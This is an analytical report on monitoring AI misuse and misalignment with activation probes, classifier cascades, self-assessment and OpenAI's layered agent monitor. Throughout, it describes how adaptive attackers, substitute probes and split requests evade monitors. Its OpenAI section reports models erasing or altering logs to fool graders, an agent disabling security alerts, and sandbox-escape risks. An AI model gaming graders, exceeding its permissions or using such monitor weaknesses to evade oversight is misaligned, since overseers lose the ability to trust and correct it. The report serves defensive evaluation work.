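| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The selected probe largely fixes the problem with length. It misses 3% of long attacks, half as many as Flash, and also does better than Flash on known jailbreaks. It raises false alarms on 6.7% of legitimate security questions, compared with 14.1% for Flash.

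The probe does much worse on attacks that develop over several turns, missing about a quarter of them, nearly twice as many as Flash. More data might help, since the training set had only 41 multi-turn conversations, but an attack whose purpose becomes clear only over a whole conversation may also be hard to detect in a ten-token window. The probe is also weak on the red-team prompts.

The differences between the best designs are too small to rank them. The team trained each design 100 times from different random starting weights and kept the version that did best on the validation set. When they simulated repeating this process, the selected probe beat AlphaEvolve's final design 51% of the time. Both reliably beat the mean probe and the plain attention probe.

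Other researchers have found similar advantages and drawbacks in taking a maximum. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares ways of detecting false statements in a model's answers. On one model, the maximum beat the mean by 8.1 points of AUROC with answers of up to 256 tokens, and by 12.1 points with answers of up to 1,024. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that designs like Google's let a few tokens decide the outcome, so an innocent expert who uses the vocabulary of a dangerous field gets flagged. Their probe averages the eight highest-scoring windows instead of relying on one, and its training penalises uneven scores on harmless examples. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this raised recall by about 36% relative to strong earlier designs.

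Even so, He and colleagues found that their probe had trouble with long professional conversations full of technical terms, because sustained expert discussion can produce the same steady pattern of scores as a malicious plan. Their weapons-related test exchanges averaged about 3,000 tokens, so it is unclear how well the probe would work on prompts 300 times as long.

### When the probe decides alone

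The team also combined the selected probe with a language model in the two-threshold cascade described earlier, which relies on the probe alone only when its score is very low or very high.

To find the two thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a hypothetical system that sends every prompt to the language model. They then move prompts to the probe one at a time, working inwards from the lowest and highest scores. Each move avoids a call to the language model and changes the total error by the difference between the probe's error and the language model's error on that prompt. Moving the prompts with extreme scores can reduce the total error, since the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong. Closer to the middle, the probe becomes unreliable, and each further move increases the error.

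A cascade of the probe and the language model can make fewer mistakes than either alone. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 prompts have extreme probe scores and 100 fall in the middle. On the 900, the probe makes 8 mistakes and the language model 12. On the 100, the probe makes 20 and the language model 8. The probe alone therefore makes 28 mistakes and the language model alone makes 20. The cascade uses the probe for the 900 and the language model for the 100, so it makes 16 mistakes and runs the language model on only a tenth of the prompts.

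In Google's test, a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues also write that a cascade can miss fewer attacks than the language model alone while using it on less than 10% of prompts. The graph they cite for this shows the weighted error, which counts false alarms heavily, and they do not give the cascade's miss rate for each type of attack. They say in one place that the best setting passes 8% of prompts to Flash, and in another that it passes about 3%. The error bars for most settings overlap, so the large saving in cost is better established than the small gain in accuracy.

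That gain is somewhat surprising, because the probe reads the activations of the same model that serves as the second stage, so the two are likely to make the same errors. The gain suggests that their errors differ at least when the probe's score is extreme, perhaps because the probe was trained on thousands of expert labels while Flash had only written instructions. The team tried eight other sets of instructions, and none reduced both misses and false alarms. Neither did replacing Flash with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks of every type and cost more.

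### What Google put into service

Kramár and colleagues state that their findings informed the successful deployment of probes against cyberattacks in public versions of Gemini. This is important evidence that probes are practical at the scale of a major product. However, they publish no recall or false-positive rate from live traffic, so readers can't tell how well the deployed probes work. They also don't say which design Google runs, where the thresholds are, whether a language model checks the probe's alarms, or what happens to a user whose prompt triggers one.

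The tests covered only monitors that read prompts, which can't detect when a reply is more harmful than the request suggested. The team leaves monitoring of replies to future work. They also did not try combining activations from all layers, as Anthropic did.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is also no longer a recent model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's approach to safety for a much newer one. Google would have to remeasure the figures in the table for each successor.

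### Attackers who adapt

A user who rephrases a request after each refusal is adapting to the model, but not necessarily to the monitor. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, draw this distinction precisely. An attacker is adaptive if, while preparing an attack, they query some version of the monitor and use its scores or decisions to improve the attack. Adaptive attackers then differ in what they know and what they can query:

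- A no-box attacker knows how the monitor works and can build copies of it, but can't query the one in service.
- A black-box attacker can also submit inputs to the monitor in service and observe its decisions.
- A white-box attacker has the monitor's internal parameters as well.

How a company responds to alarms affects what kind of attacker it faces. Blocking a reply immediately reveals the monitor's decision to the user, which gives an ordinary user some of the abilities of a black-box attacker, whereas silently flagging the conversation for review reveals nothing about that decision.

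Google's selected probe missed 42% of the red-team prompts and Flash missed 21%. The team counted a rewritten prompt as an attack only if a judging model found Gemini's reply to it at least as harmful as the reply that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. The automated attacker made only one attempt at each request in the final test, so a person who kept trying would presumably succeed more often.

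Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and they cite researchers who argue that doing so is extremely difficult and may be impossible. Researchers have also published attacks that evade activation probes specifically.

### Retraining, secrecy and secret keys

Developers can respond to attackers who adapt by retraining the probe whenever a new kind of attack is discovered, and probes are well suited to this. Google trained its probes on about 3,000 examples and stored the activations on disk, so it could try a new design without running Gemini again. Retraining for a new attack might not take many examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes trained on thousands of negative examples and only a few positive ones, sometimes as few as one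 to three. However, they tested probes for spam and dishonesty in settings where nobody was trying to defeat the probe.

Developers have to recheck their probes after ordinary model updates, which can make the probes less accurate. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, altered the models and tested the unchanged probes again. Storing the model's numbers at lower precision made little difference. After fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports losses of about 8 to 10 points on another small model. Duan restored the probe in all 111 cases that needed it by aligning the new activations with the old ones, which required no new labels.

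These results suggest that Google could keep a probe working as Gemini changes. They are weaker evidence that Google could keep up with attackers, because a developer can retrain a probe only on attacks it knows about, and an attack that evades the monitor doesn't trigger an alert.

A second reply is to keep the monitor secret. An attacker with an exact copy can test attacks in private until one works, and that attack will also work against the original. Keeping only the probe's weights secret does little to prevent this if the attacker has the model, because they can train a substitute probe on its activations. In one test by Aremu and colleagues, attacks prepared without consulting any monitor evaded an ordinary probe 75% of the time, while attacks prepared against a separately trained substitute evaded it 93% of the time, because two probes trained for the same purpose tend to learn nearly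 the same direction. Google is better protected because Gemini's weights are not public, so an outsider can't train a substitute on its activations. But this protection lasts only while the weights stay private, and it doesn't prevent users from learning from blocked attempts.

Aremu and colleagues, at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, propose a third reply, which they first posted in March 2026. They follow an old principle of cryptography, that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. An ordinary probe can't meet this standard, because it looks for a direction that anyone with the model can find. Their method, activation watermarking, creates a new direction and keeps it secret:

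1. The developer uses a secret key to generate a random direction w in the model's activation space.
2. The developer fine-tunes the model so that its activations point towards w when it writes something harmful, and away from w otherwise. A penalty keeps the model's choice of words close to what it was before.
3. When the model is in use, the monitor measures the angle between w and the activations for each token of the reply. It raises an alarm if their average alignment, with later tokens counting more, is above a threshold.

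A high-dimensional space contains a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions. An attacker can build a copy of the system with a different key, but an attack that avoids one direction may still align with another.

The test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with all monitors set to a false-positive rate of 1%. No-box adaptive attacks evaded the watermark 37% of the time on average. They evaded two widely used text classifiers 79% and 85% of the time, and the ordinary probe 93% of the time. Attackers who prepared their prompts against four different keys at once did no better against a fifth (38%), though this figure comes from only 16 prompts. The fine-tuning lowered the model's scores on mathematics and coding tests by up to about two percentage points.

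The watermark's advantage is smaller if the attacker doesn't prepare the attack against a monitor. When the researchers used the same attack method without consulting any monitor, the prompts evaded the watermark 68% of the time, well above 37%. Preparing an attack against the wrong key evidently made it less effective, so an attacker who knew this would skip that step. The fair comparison is then between each monitor's worst result, which is 68% evasion for the watermark and 88% to 93% for the others. The watermark is still an improvement, but it misses most of these attacks.

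Aremu and colleagues also make no claims about more powerful attackers who can query the deployed monitor, which may include users of any system that visibly blocks replies. An attacker who obtained the key could build an exact copy of the monitor. The watermark monitors replies, so it could complement a probe that monitors prompts, like Google's, but nobody has reported testing the two together.

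### What a test on fixed data can support

Sampling error can't explain the drop in missed long attacks from 88% to 3% in Google's test, so the change of design clearly worked on prompts of this kind. The false-positive rate of 0.7% on ordinary short prompts is based on about 33,000 examples, so it is precise to within about 0.1 percentage points for that mix of traffic. Other figures are much less certain. The published percentages suggest that the test included only 61 harmless multi-turn conversations about security and that the selected probe flagged 7 of them, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 22%.

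Even a precise figure may not hold for different traffic. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) measured how well thresholds set on one dataset work on another. One experiment used probes to predict whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a software tool's output. Thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20% on new tasks. Another probe in the experiment had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms.

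In a further experiment, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for choosing a threshold and declined to set one, because guaranteeing a false-positive rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59. The guarantee also assumes that future traffic resembles those cases. Gao stresses that developers must also count false positives in the right unit. If a monitor has ten independent chances to raise an alarm during an agent's task, a false-positive rate of 5% per chance becomes 40% per task. The same applies to a probe that rechecks a conversation after every message.

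More data and better sampling can reduce all of these problems, but a miss rate on fixed data still doesn't measure how often an adaptive attacker would succeed. The selected probe's 3% miss rate on long attacks means that it failed to detect 3% of the long attacks in a particular collection. An attacker who discovers what those undetected attacks have in common can use only attacks of that kind, and a fixed test doesn't measure how much work that discovery would take.

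## Anthropic's combined classifiers and Claude's self-assessment

Anthropic has tried to measure that work directly by offering people up to $35,000 to break the monitors that guard its Claude models and counting the attempts and hours they needed. The resulting system, which Cunningham and colleagues call Constitutional Classifiers++, is meant to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Unlike Google's probes, which judge only the prompt, it also checks the reply as Claude writes it and can cut it off partway.

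### From two separate classifiers to a cascade

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the original version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It used two language models as classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for Claude's reply. Their training examples came from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what Claude may help with. Claude may help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the most strictly controlled chemicals. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the pair cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

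Neither classifier saw the whole exchange, and some attacks got through because each half of the exchange looked harmless on its own. These attacks also made Claude worse at the task. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, one attack lowered Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 32% and another lowered it to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues were not much reassured by this, because the gap between the two lower scores suggests that other attacks could degrade the answers less.

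Anthropic replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads both the prompt and the reply. It judges the prompt first, then judges the reply in small batches of tokens as Claude produces them, each time together with the conversation so far. This took 50% more compute than the old pair, because a larger model now had to read the replies.

To reduce compute, the team put a smaller exchange classifier, about a third of the size of the main one, in front of it. The smaller classifier reads all traffic and passes on about 10%. If running the main classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, this cascade takes about 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, more than three quarters of it in the first stage. The final version replaces the first stage with a linear probe on Claude's activations, which takes almost no compute. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about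 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of what the two-classifier cascade uses. Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at roughly 1% of the compute used to run Claude Opus 4.

### Training a probe to judge an unfinished reply

A probe that can interrupt a reply must score every token, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Two replies may open with the same paragraph before one of them gives weapons instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph, even though it is harmless.

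Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by giving each position t in the exchange its own weight in the training loss:

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ), where s runs over all positions.

Here zₜ is the probe's score at position t, averaged over the sliding window before the sigmoid is applied. The constant τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores.

In an exchange with three positions, the probe might give scores of −4, −2 and 3, which receive weights of 0.1%, 0.7% and 99.2%. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.07, compared with 2.06 if all positions counted equally, so training no longer penalizes the probe for giving the harmless opening low scores. If the exchange is harmless, the score of 3 is a false alarm, and the loss is about 3.0 instead of the 1.1 it would be with equal weights. The heavier penalty makes sense because one false alarm partway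 through a reply cuts off everything after it.

In a test on stored attacks, about 1.4% succeeded against a probe trained this way on Claude Sonnet 4. The probe did better than the smaller text classifier and almost as well as the main one, which the team fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Success rates in this test may be somewhat too low, because the team counted an attack as stopped if the monitor raised an alarm at any point in the reply, even after some harmful text had been sent.

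### How the probe and the classifier decide together

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the text classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Suppose, for illustration, that the system stops a reply when the final score exceeds 1. A probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −4 give −0.15, so Claude continues the reply. A probe score of 1 and a classifier score of 3 give 1.9, so the system stops it. Either monitor can outweigh the other, whereas in Google's cascade a sufficiently high probe score decides the outcome by itself.

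Anthropic tested the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 in a "shadow deployment", in which a system scores traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 55,000 of every million exchanges to the second stage, which cleared about 99% of them, and the system would have refused the remaining 500 or so. The second stage did not check the other roughly 945,000 exchanges, so it could not catch any harmful ones the probe had missed.

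### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic gave each red-teamer eight questions about dangerous weapons and asked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them. A "high-risk vulnerability" is a strategy that gets answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. The compute figures below are relative to the old pair of classifiers.

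| System | Compute | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals on real traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

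The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the version with the probe. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on all eight questions.

Cunningham and colleagues describe this system as the most robust of the four, but a single vulnerability is weak evidence for a ranking. At the old pair's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. At the rate of the cascade without a probe, the expected number is 1.7, so finding one is not unusual. The comparison is also imperfect because Anthropic changed the rewards, half of the questions and the model under attack between campaigns.

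The evidence for reading the whole exchange is somewhat stronger. The three systems that do so had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old pair's rate, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in twenty. The probe's clear benefit is that it cut compute by a factor of eight with no sign of lost robustness.

The failure to find a universal jailbreak should also be interpreted cautiously. The bounty programme had found none for the cascade of two text classifiers either, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues add that bugs in the surrounding software can create effective jailbreaks even when the classifiers are perfect.

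Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate for harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. In the paper, the figure is the share of all queries refused, so some of those refusals may have been correct. When Anthropic rebuilt the older design for this comparison, the rebuilt version refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one.

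### Evidence that probes and text classifiers err on different cases

Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had not gone into training to test whether the monitors tended to fail on the same exchanges. They compared the monitors after setting each one to refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

The researchers first ranked the exchanges by each monitor's score. The main text classifier's ranking correlated less with the probe's than with the smaller text classifier's. They then averaged the scores of pairs of monitors. Combining the probe with the main text classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either alone, while combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly. Both results agree with the finding in *Activation Monitoring* that probes and text classifiers make unrelated errors.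 The monitors tested here are similar to ones that Anthropic runs in a product.

But neither result is a joint miss rate, the share of attacks that both monitors miss. A rank correlation covers all the exchanges, including the many that both monitors catch easily. If two monitors score 100 attacks, give the same five the lowest scores and order the other 95 in unrelated ways, their rank correlation is only about 0.14. Yet if each monitor's threshold lets five attacks through, both miss the same five, and the second monitor catches none of the attacks that the first one misses.

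The gain from averaging is more persuasive, but it could come from unrelated false alarms rather than unrelated misses. Suppose each monitor needs a threshold of 4 to avoid flagging a few harmless conversations that score just under 4. An attack that scores 3 on both monitors gets past both. If the harmless conversations that score nearly 4 on one monitor score −4 on the other, their averages are below zero. The developer can then set a threshold of 2 for the average and catch the attack. This improves detection, but it doesn't show that either monitor catches attacks the other misses.

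The team also chose the weights for each average on the same exchanges it used to measure the result, which makes the averages look slightly better than they are. This makes little difference for the combinations that include the probe, because equal weights did nearly as well.

It is also unclear why the probe's judgments differ. The probe read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than the Haiku models, so it may have benefited from a more capable model's processing of the text rather than from reading activations. Comparing the probe with a text classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4 would help separate the two explanations, and Anthropic had already used such a classifier to label the probe's training data.

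The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. Setting every monitor to the same refusal rate on general conversations hides this kind of difference. In the cascade, the text classifier can overrule the probe on such requests, so most of the extra false alarms only use extra compute.

Anthropic also claims that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate Claude's final output more easily than its internal representations. The red-teaming doesn't test that claim, since participants attacked the whole system. Aremu and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on an ordinary probe and nearly always succeeded, but they could run the model themselves, which Anthropic's users can't do.

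### Classifiers on newer Claude models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It shares its weights with Claude Mythos 5, a version for vetted partners, but has extra safeguards because the underlying model is so capable at hacking and biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models states that blocking classifiers for chemical and biological weapons run on all recent frontier Claude models. Fable 5 adds classifiers for cybersecurity, broader biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers).

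Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* traces these filters to the two Constitutional Classifiers papers. In a post on the biology safeguards, Anthropic describes the classifiers as smaller automated AI systems, which fits a text classifier better than a probe. It is therefore uncertain how much the newer filters rely on probes.

When one of the new classifiers flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers it. Users therefore get a weaker answer instead of a refusal after a false alarm, and Anthropic has made the classifiers much stricter. In the first days after release, even the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch. Anthropic says it expected many false alarms in biology and accepted them because misuse there could be catastrophic. The earlier system's 0.05% refusal rate is therefore a poor estimate of how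 often users of Fable 5 encounter a safeguard.

Anthropic reports that its own and outside testing found its cybersecurity classifiers extremely difficult but not impossible to break. After someone reported a bypass, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block the behaviour in the report, although every other model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic has also published a list of the harms that the classifiers do and do not target, along with a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Outsiders need such a list to interpret a recall figure, because a request that a classifier deliberately allows is not a miss. The list can change between models; according to the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic now allows searches for vulnerabilities in source code.

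Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one, a case of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. That could mean the stricter safeguards work, but Fable 5 was available for less than three months of that period, and the report can only cover misuse that Anthropic noticed.

Classifiers also protect only the traffic they run on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in coverage that measuring recall would not have revealed.

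### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

In October 2026, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, described a monitor that needs neither a probe nor a second model. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction that asks Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then writes a compact assessment with five parts:

- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
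- what kind of harm
- how urgently a human should review it
- whether Claude refused
- a one-sentence explanation.

Like a probe, self-assessment reuses work the model has already done. A language model stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache, so it doesn't have to process the conversation again for every new token. A separate monitor would have to process all of a 20,000-token conversation, while Claude needs to process only the instruction and its own short answer, perhaps a hundred tokens. Self-assessment still takes far more computation than a probe, but it also produces a reason that a reviewer can read.

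The other advantage is that the monitor improves whenever the model does. A small classifier may fail to follow an expert conversation that the larger model just had.

Business Today reports that self-assessment covers a large part of Claude's traffic and every Claude model since Fable 5. Users don't see the assessments, which flag conversations for later investigation but don't block anything. Zhang and colleagues write that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, and has helped improve the other classifiers. This is good evidence that self-assessment adds something to the classifiers, although Zhang and colleagues don't say in their summary how many such cases there were.

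### What the agreement figures leave out

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is a language model with written instructions. Its verdicts are treated as correct, so the 78% measures agreement with that classifier rather than recall of actually harmful conversations.

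Let R be the stronger classifier's recall, a the share of its correct catches that self-assessment also flags, and m the share of its misses that self-assessment flags. Then

recall of self-assessment = R × a + (1 − R) × m.

The published comparison estimates a at about 0.78 but gives no information about R or m. If R is 80%, self-assessment's recall could be anywhere from 62% (if it catches nothing that the stronger classifier misses) to 82% (if it catches everything that the stronger classifier misses). The low end is a serious possibility if the stronger classifier is also a Claude model, because Kim and colleagues found that errors overlap more between models from the same company.

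The true false-positive rate, by contrast, may be slightly below 1%, because this comparison counts a flag as a false alarm even when self-assessment correctly catches misuse that the stronger classifier missed. Anthropic's report of newly discovered misuse suggests that this happens. Even so, 1% of a million conversations is 10,000, so the priority score matters because it lets reviewers start with the most urgent cases, where agreement is also highest.

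The 78% also doesn't show how well self-assessment performs when Claude has helped the user. For example, the stronger classifier might flag 1,000 conversations, of which Claude refused 700 and answered 300. If self-assessment flagged 665 of the refused conversations and 115 of the answered ones, it would flag 780 in total, or 78%, but miss 62% of the answered ones. Flagging refused requests is still useful for finding accounts that keep trying. Since each assessment records whether Claude refused, Anthropic could report results for the two groups separately.

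### Why a model may repeat its mistake when it reviews it

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that a separate moderation model, however limited, is at least isolated from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate. Self-assessment lacks this isolation because the same weights produce the reply and the review, and the attacker's text is still in the conversation during the review. If Claude answered because it didn't recognise a request as dangerous, it may well miss the danger again when it reviews the exchange. A user who knows about the assessment can also try to influence it, and according to Business Today, Anthropic concedes that the method may miss people who deliberately try to bypass its safeguards.

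Claude's failures to refuse and its failures to flag may not overlap completely. When Claude writes a reply, it is trying to help the user, and the later instruction gives it a different task. The finished reply is also new evidence, since a request can look ambiguous until someone has answered it in full. Comparing the two kinds of failure would show whether these differences matter much.

The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ also depends on Claude's processing, so it can be wrong when Claude misunderstands a conversation. But it was trained on labelled examples to recognise activations associated with harm, and it doesn't depend on what Claude would write about the conversation. A classifier that doesn't use the main model's activations also checks escalated exchanges. O'Shei expects companies to keep both kinds of check, with self-assessment for subtle misuse over several turns and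 fixed controls that the model's own reasoning can't override.

### Harm spread over many requests

All of these monitors judge one exchange or one conversation. An attacker can split an operation into many requests, each of which an innocent user might also make. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the evidence is in the combination of requests.

Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and attackers make a certain kind of request twice as often as other users. One such request raises the odds that the sender is an attacker from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Twenty from the same account, if each is independent evidence, multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, to roughly 100 to 1. In reality the evidence builds up more slowly, because an honest security engineer will also make many such requests in a row. A monitor can use this evidence only if someone stores the requests so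 that it can examine them together.

Some of Anthropic's business customers don't let it keep copies of their prompts and replies, an arrangement called zero data retention, so its safeguards could only screen their requests one at a time. Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as a public beta on 23 November 2026 to change this. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* explains that conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys, and automated systems search them for patterns across requests. Anthropic says this might catch operations like one against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The system also looks for agents that exceed their users' intentions, for instance by breaking into an internal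 database, so it covers some misalignment as well as misuse.

When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a file that Anthropic calls a "Safety Case". This file is an alert, unrelated to the structured safety arguments of the same name. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) reports that the file lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or replies. The customer's security team reads the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, which can't read them itself.

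This works well when the culprit is a rogue employee, an intruder with stolen login details or an agent that has exceeded its authority, because the customer wants to know about them all. It works less well if the customer is the one misusing Claude, since the people who review the alerts answer to the people who caused them. An attacker who splits the work across several customers' accounts or several companies' models would also leave only part of the pattern in any one customer's storage.

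## OpenAI's four-layer monitor for misaligned agents

OpenAI built its monitoring system to detect misbehaviour by its own models, mostly while they work inside the company. These agents write code for OpenAI's staff, take capability tests, and attempt practice tasks during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for success. An agent can misbehave without a malicious user, for example by trying something forbidden when it can't finish a task by permitted means.

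The version that OpenAI described in October 2026 has four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by human responders. Layer 0 uses little compute, and each later layer uses more.

### What each layer examines

Layer 0 is a set of activation probes. OpenAI tuned them for high recall and accepts many false alarms in return, which is sensible for the first monitor in a series.

Layer 1 is a language model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, tool use and chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). For training runs of the most advanced models and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the review happens at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. Because a single turn can last a long time, OpenAI is moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes.

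Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the whole history of the case and run code in an isolated environment. The history matters because the instruction behind an action may come long before it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages. The full history suggests that the agent badly misread the instruction, but someone who saw only the disabled alerts might suspect sabotage. OpenAI runs one kind of investigator to look for security incidents that may need intervention, such as an escape from a sandbox, and another to look for behaviour that alignment researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger.

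Layer 3 applies to sensitive work, including evaluations, reinforcement learning and internal Codex use. It compares the agent's transcript with network logs, other system records and information about past incidents. This evidence is valuable because the agent did not write it. In its technical report on a July 2026 incident, OpenAI found that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to fool automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors read.

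The logs make layer 3 less likely to repeat the earlier layers' errors, but only on cases that reach it. If the reviewer in layer 1 clears an agent that has secretly connected to the internet, layer 3 never compares that agent's transcript with the logs. Layer 3 therefore mainly helps reject false alarms and judge how serious a case is. To catch what the reviewer misses, OpenAI needs network alarms that work independently of it, and has been adding those too.

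### Where OpenAI does not rely on the probes

OpenAI sends layer 1 everything that the probes flag, plus a random 5% of what they don't. The company is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment (Diario TI, *OpenAI*, 2026). Detecting these is hard for any probe, because training one requires labelled examples and nobody can label misbehaviour of a kind not yet seen. A language model with written instructions has a better chance of detecting that an unfamiliar action breaks a general rule.

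Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic go straight to the reviewer without passing through the probes. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which may mean they would flag too much of this traffic to be useful. Counting the random sample, the reviewer reads 14.5% of cases if a probe flags 10% of them, but 71.5% if it flags 70%. At the higher rate, the probe saves little compute and still causes some misses.

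Another, simpler reason to skip the probes for important work is that a first screen in a series can only lower the system's recall. OpenAI also says it relies more on monitoring and sandboxes during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. These choices suggest that OpenAI uses probes to save compute where it can tolerate some misses and runs a full review elsewhere.

### What a 5% sample can show

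The random sample gives OpenAI some information about what the probes miss. Suppose the probes clear 1,000,000 cases, 50 of which involve misbehaviour. A 5% sample would contain 50,000 cases, including an average of 2.5 bad ones. Each bad case has a 95% chance of being left out, so the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

If the reviewer finds nothing wrong in the 50,000 cases, the 3/n rule gives, with 95% confidence, an upper bound of about 6 bad cases per 100,000, or about 60 in the full million. Missing 60 cases would be an excellent result when monitoring for spam, but even one serious sandbox escape may be too many.

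Both calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every bad case it reads. If it recognises only a share s of them, the chance of finding none of the 50 becomes (1 − 0.05s)⁵⁰, and the upper bound becomes 3/(50,000s):

| Reviewer's recall on cases the probes missed | Chance that the audit finds none of the 50 | Upper bound if the audit finds none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 8% | 6 per 100,000 |
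| 80% | 13% | 7.5 per 100,000 |
| 50% | 28% | 12 per 100,000 |
| 10% | 78% | 60 per 100,000 |

If the reviewer and the probes tend to fail together, the lower rows are the realistic ones. A clean audit of any size provides no upper bound for a form of misbehaviour that the reviewer never recognises. Having a person or a stronger model recheck part of the sample would help, because it would test the reviewer as well as the probes.

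When the audit finds something, OpenAI can estimate the probes' recall. For example, if the probes flag 200 cases of real misbehaviour and the audit finds three more, the estimated number of misses is 3 × 20 = 60, and the estimated recall is 200/260, or 77%. Because this estimate extrapolates from only three cases, the true number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 175, which puts recall between 53% and 94%.

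The audit is much better at revealing a widespread problem than at stopping a single dangerous act. If the probes miss one decisive action, there is a 95% chance that nobody reviews it. If they miss 45 instances of the same behaviour, there is a 90% chance that the sample includes at least one. OpenAI would then know what to look for, but most of the instances would have gone unreviewed.

OpenAI could measure the probes more precisely by running them on the traffic that currently skips them, without acting on their results. The reviewer reads all of that traffic, so OpenAI could count how many of the reviewer's confirmed cases the probes would have missed.

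### Tests on recorded incidents

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Diario TI notes that the text of OpenAI's post gives no numerical detection rates for these tests.

Any such rates would need to separate urgent alerts from other flags, because only high-priority alerts reach responders within minutes. A serious incident left in the security review queue could cause damage before anyone reads the file.

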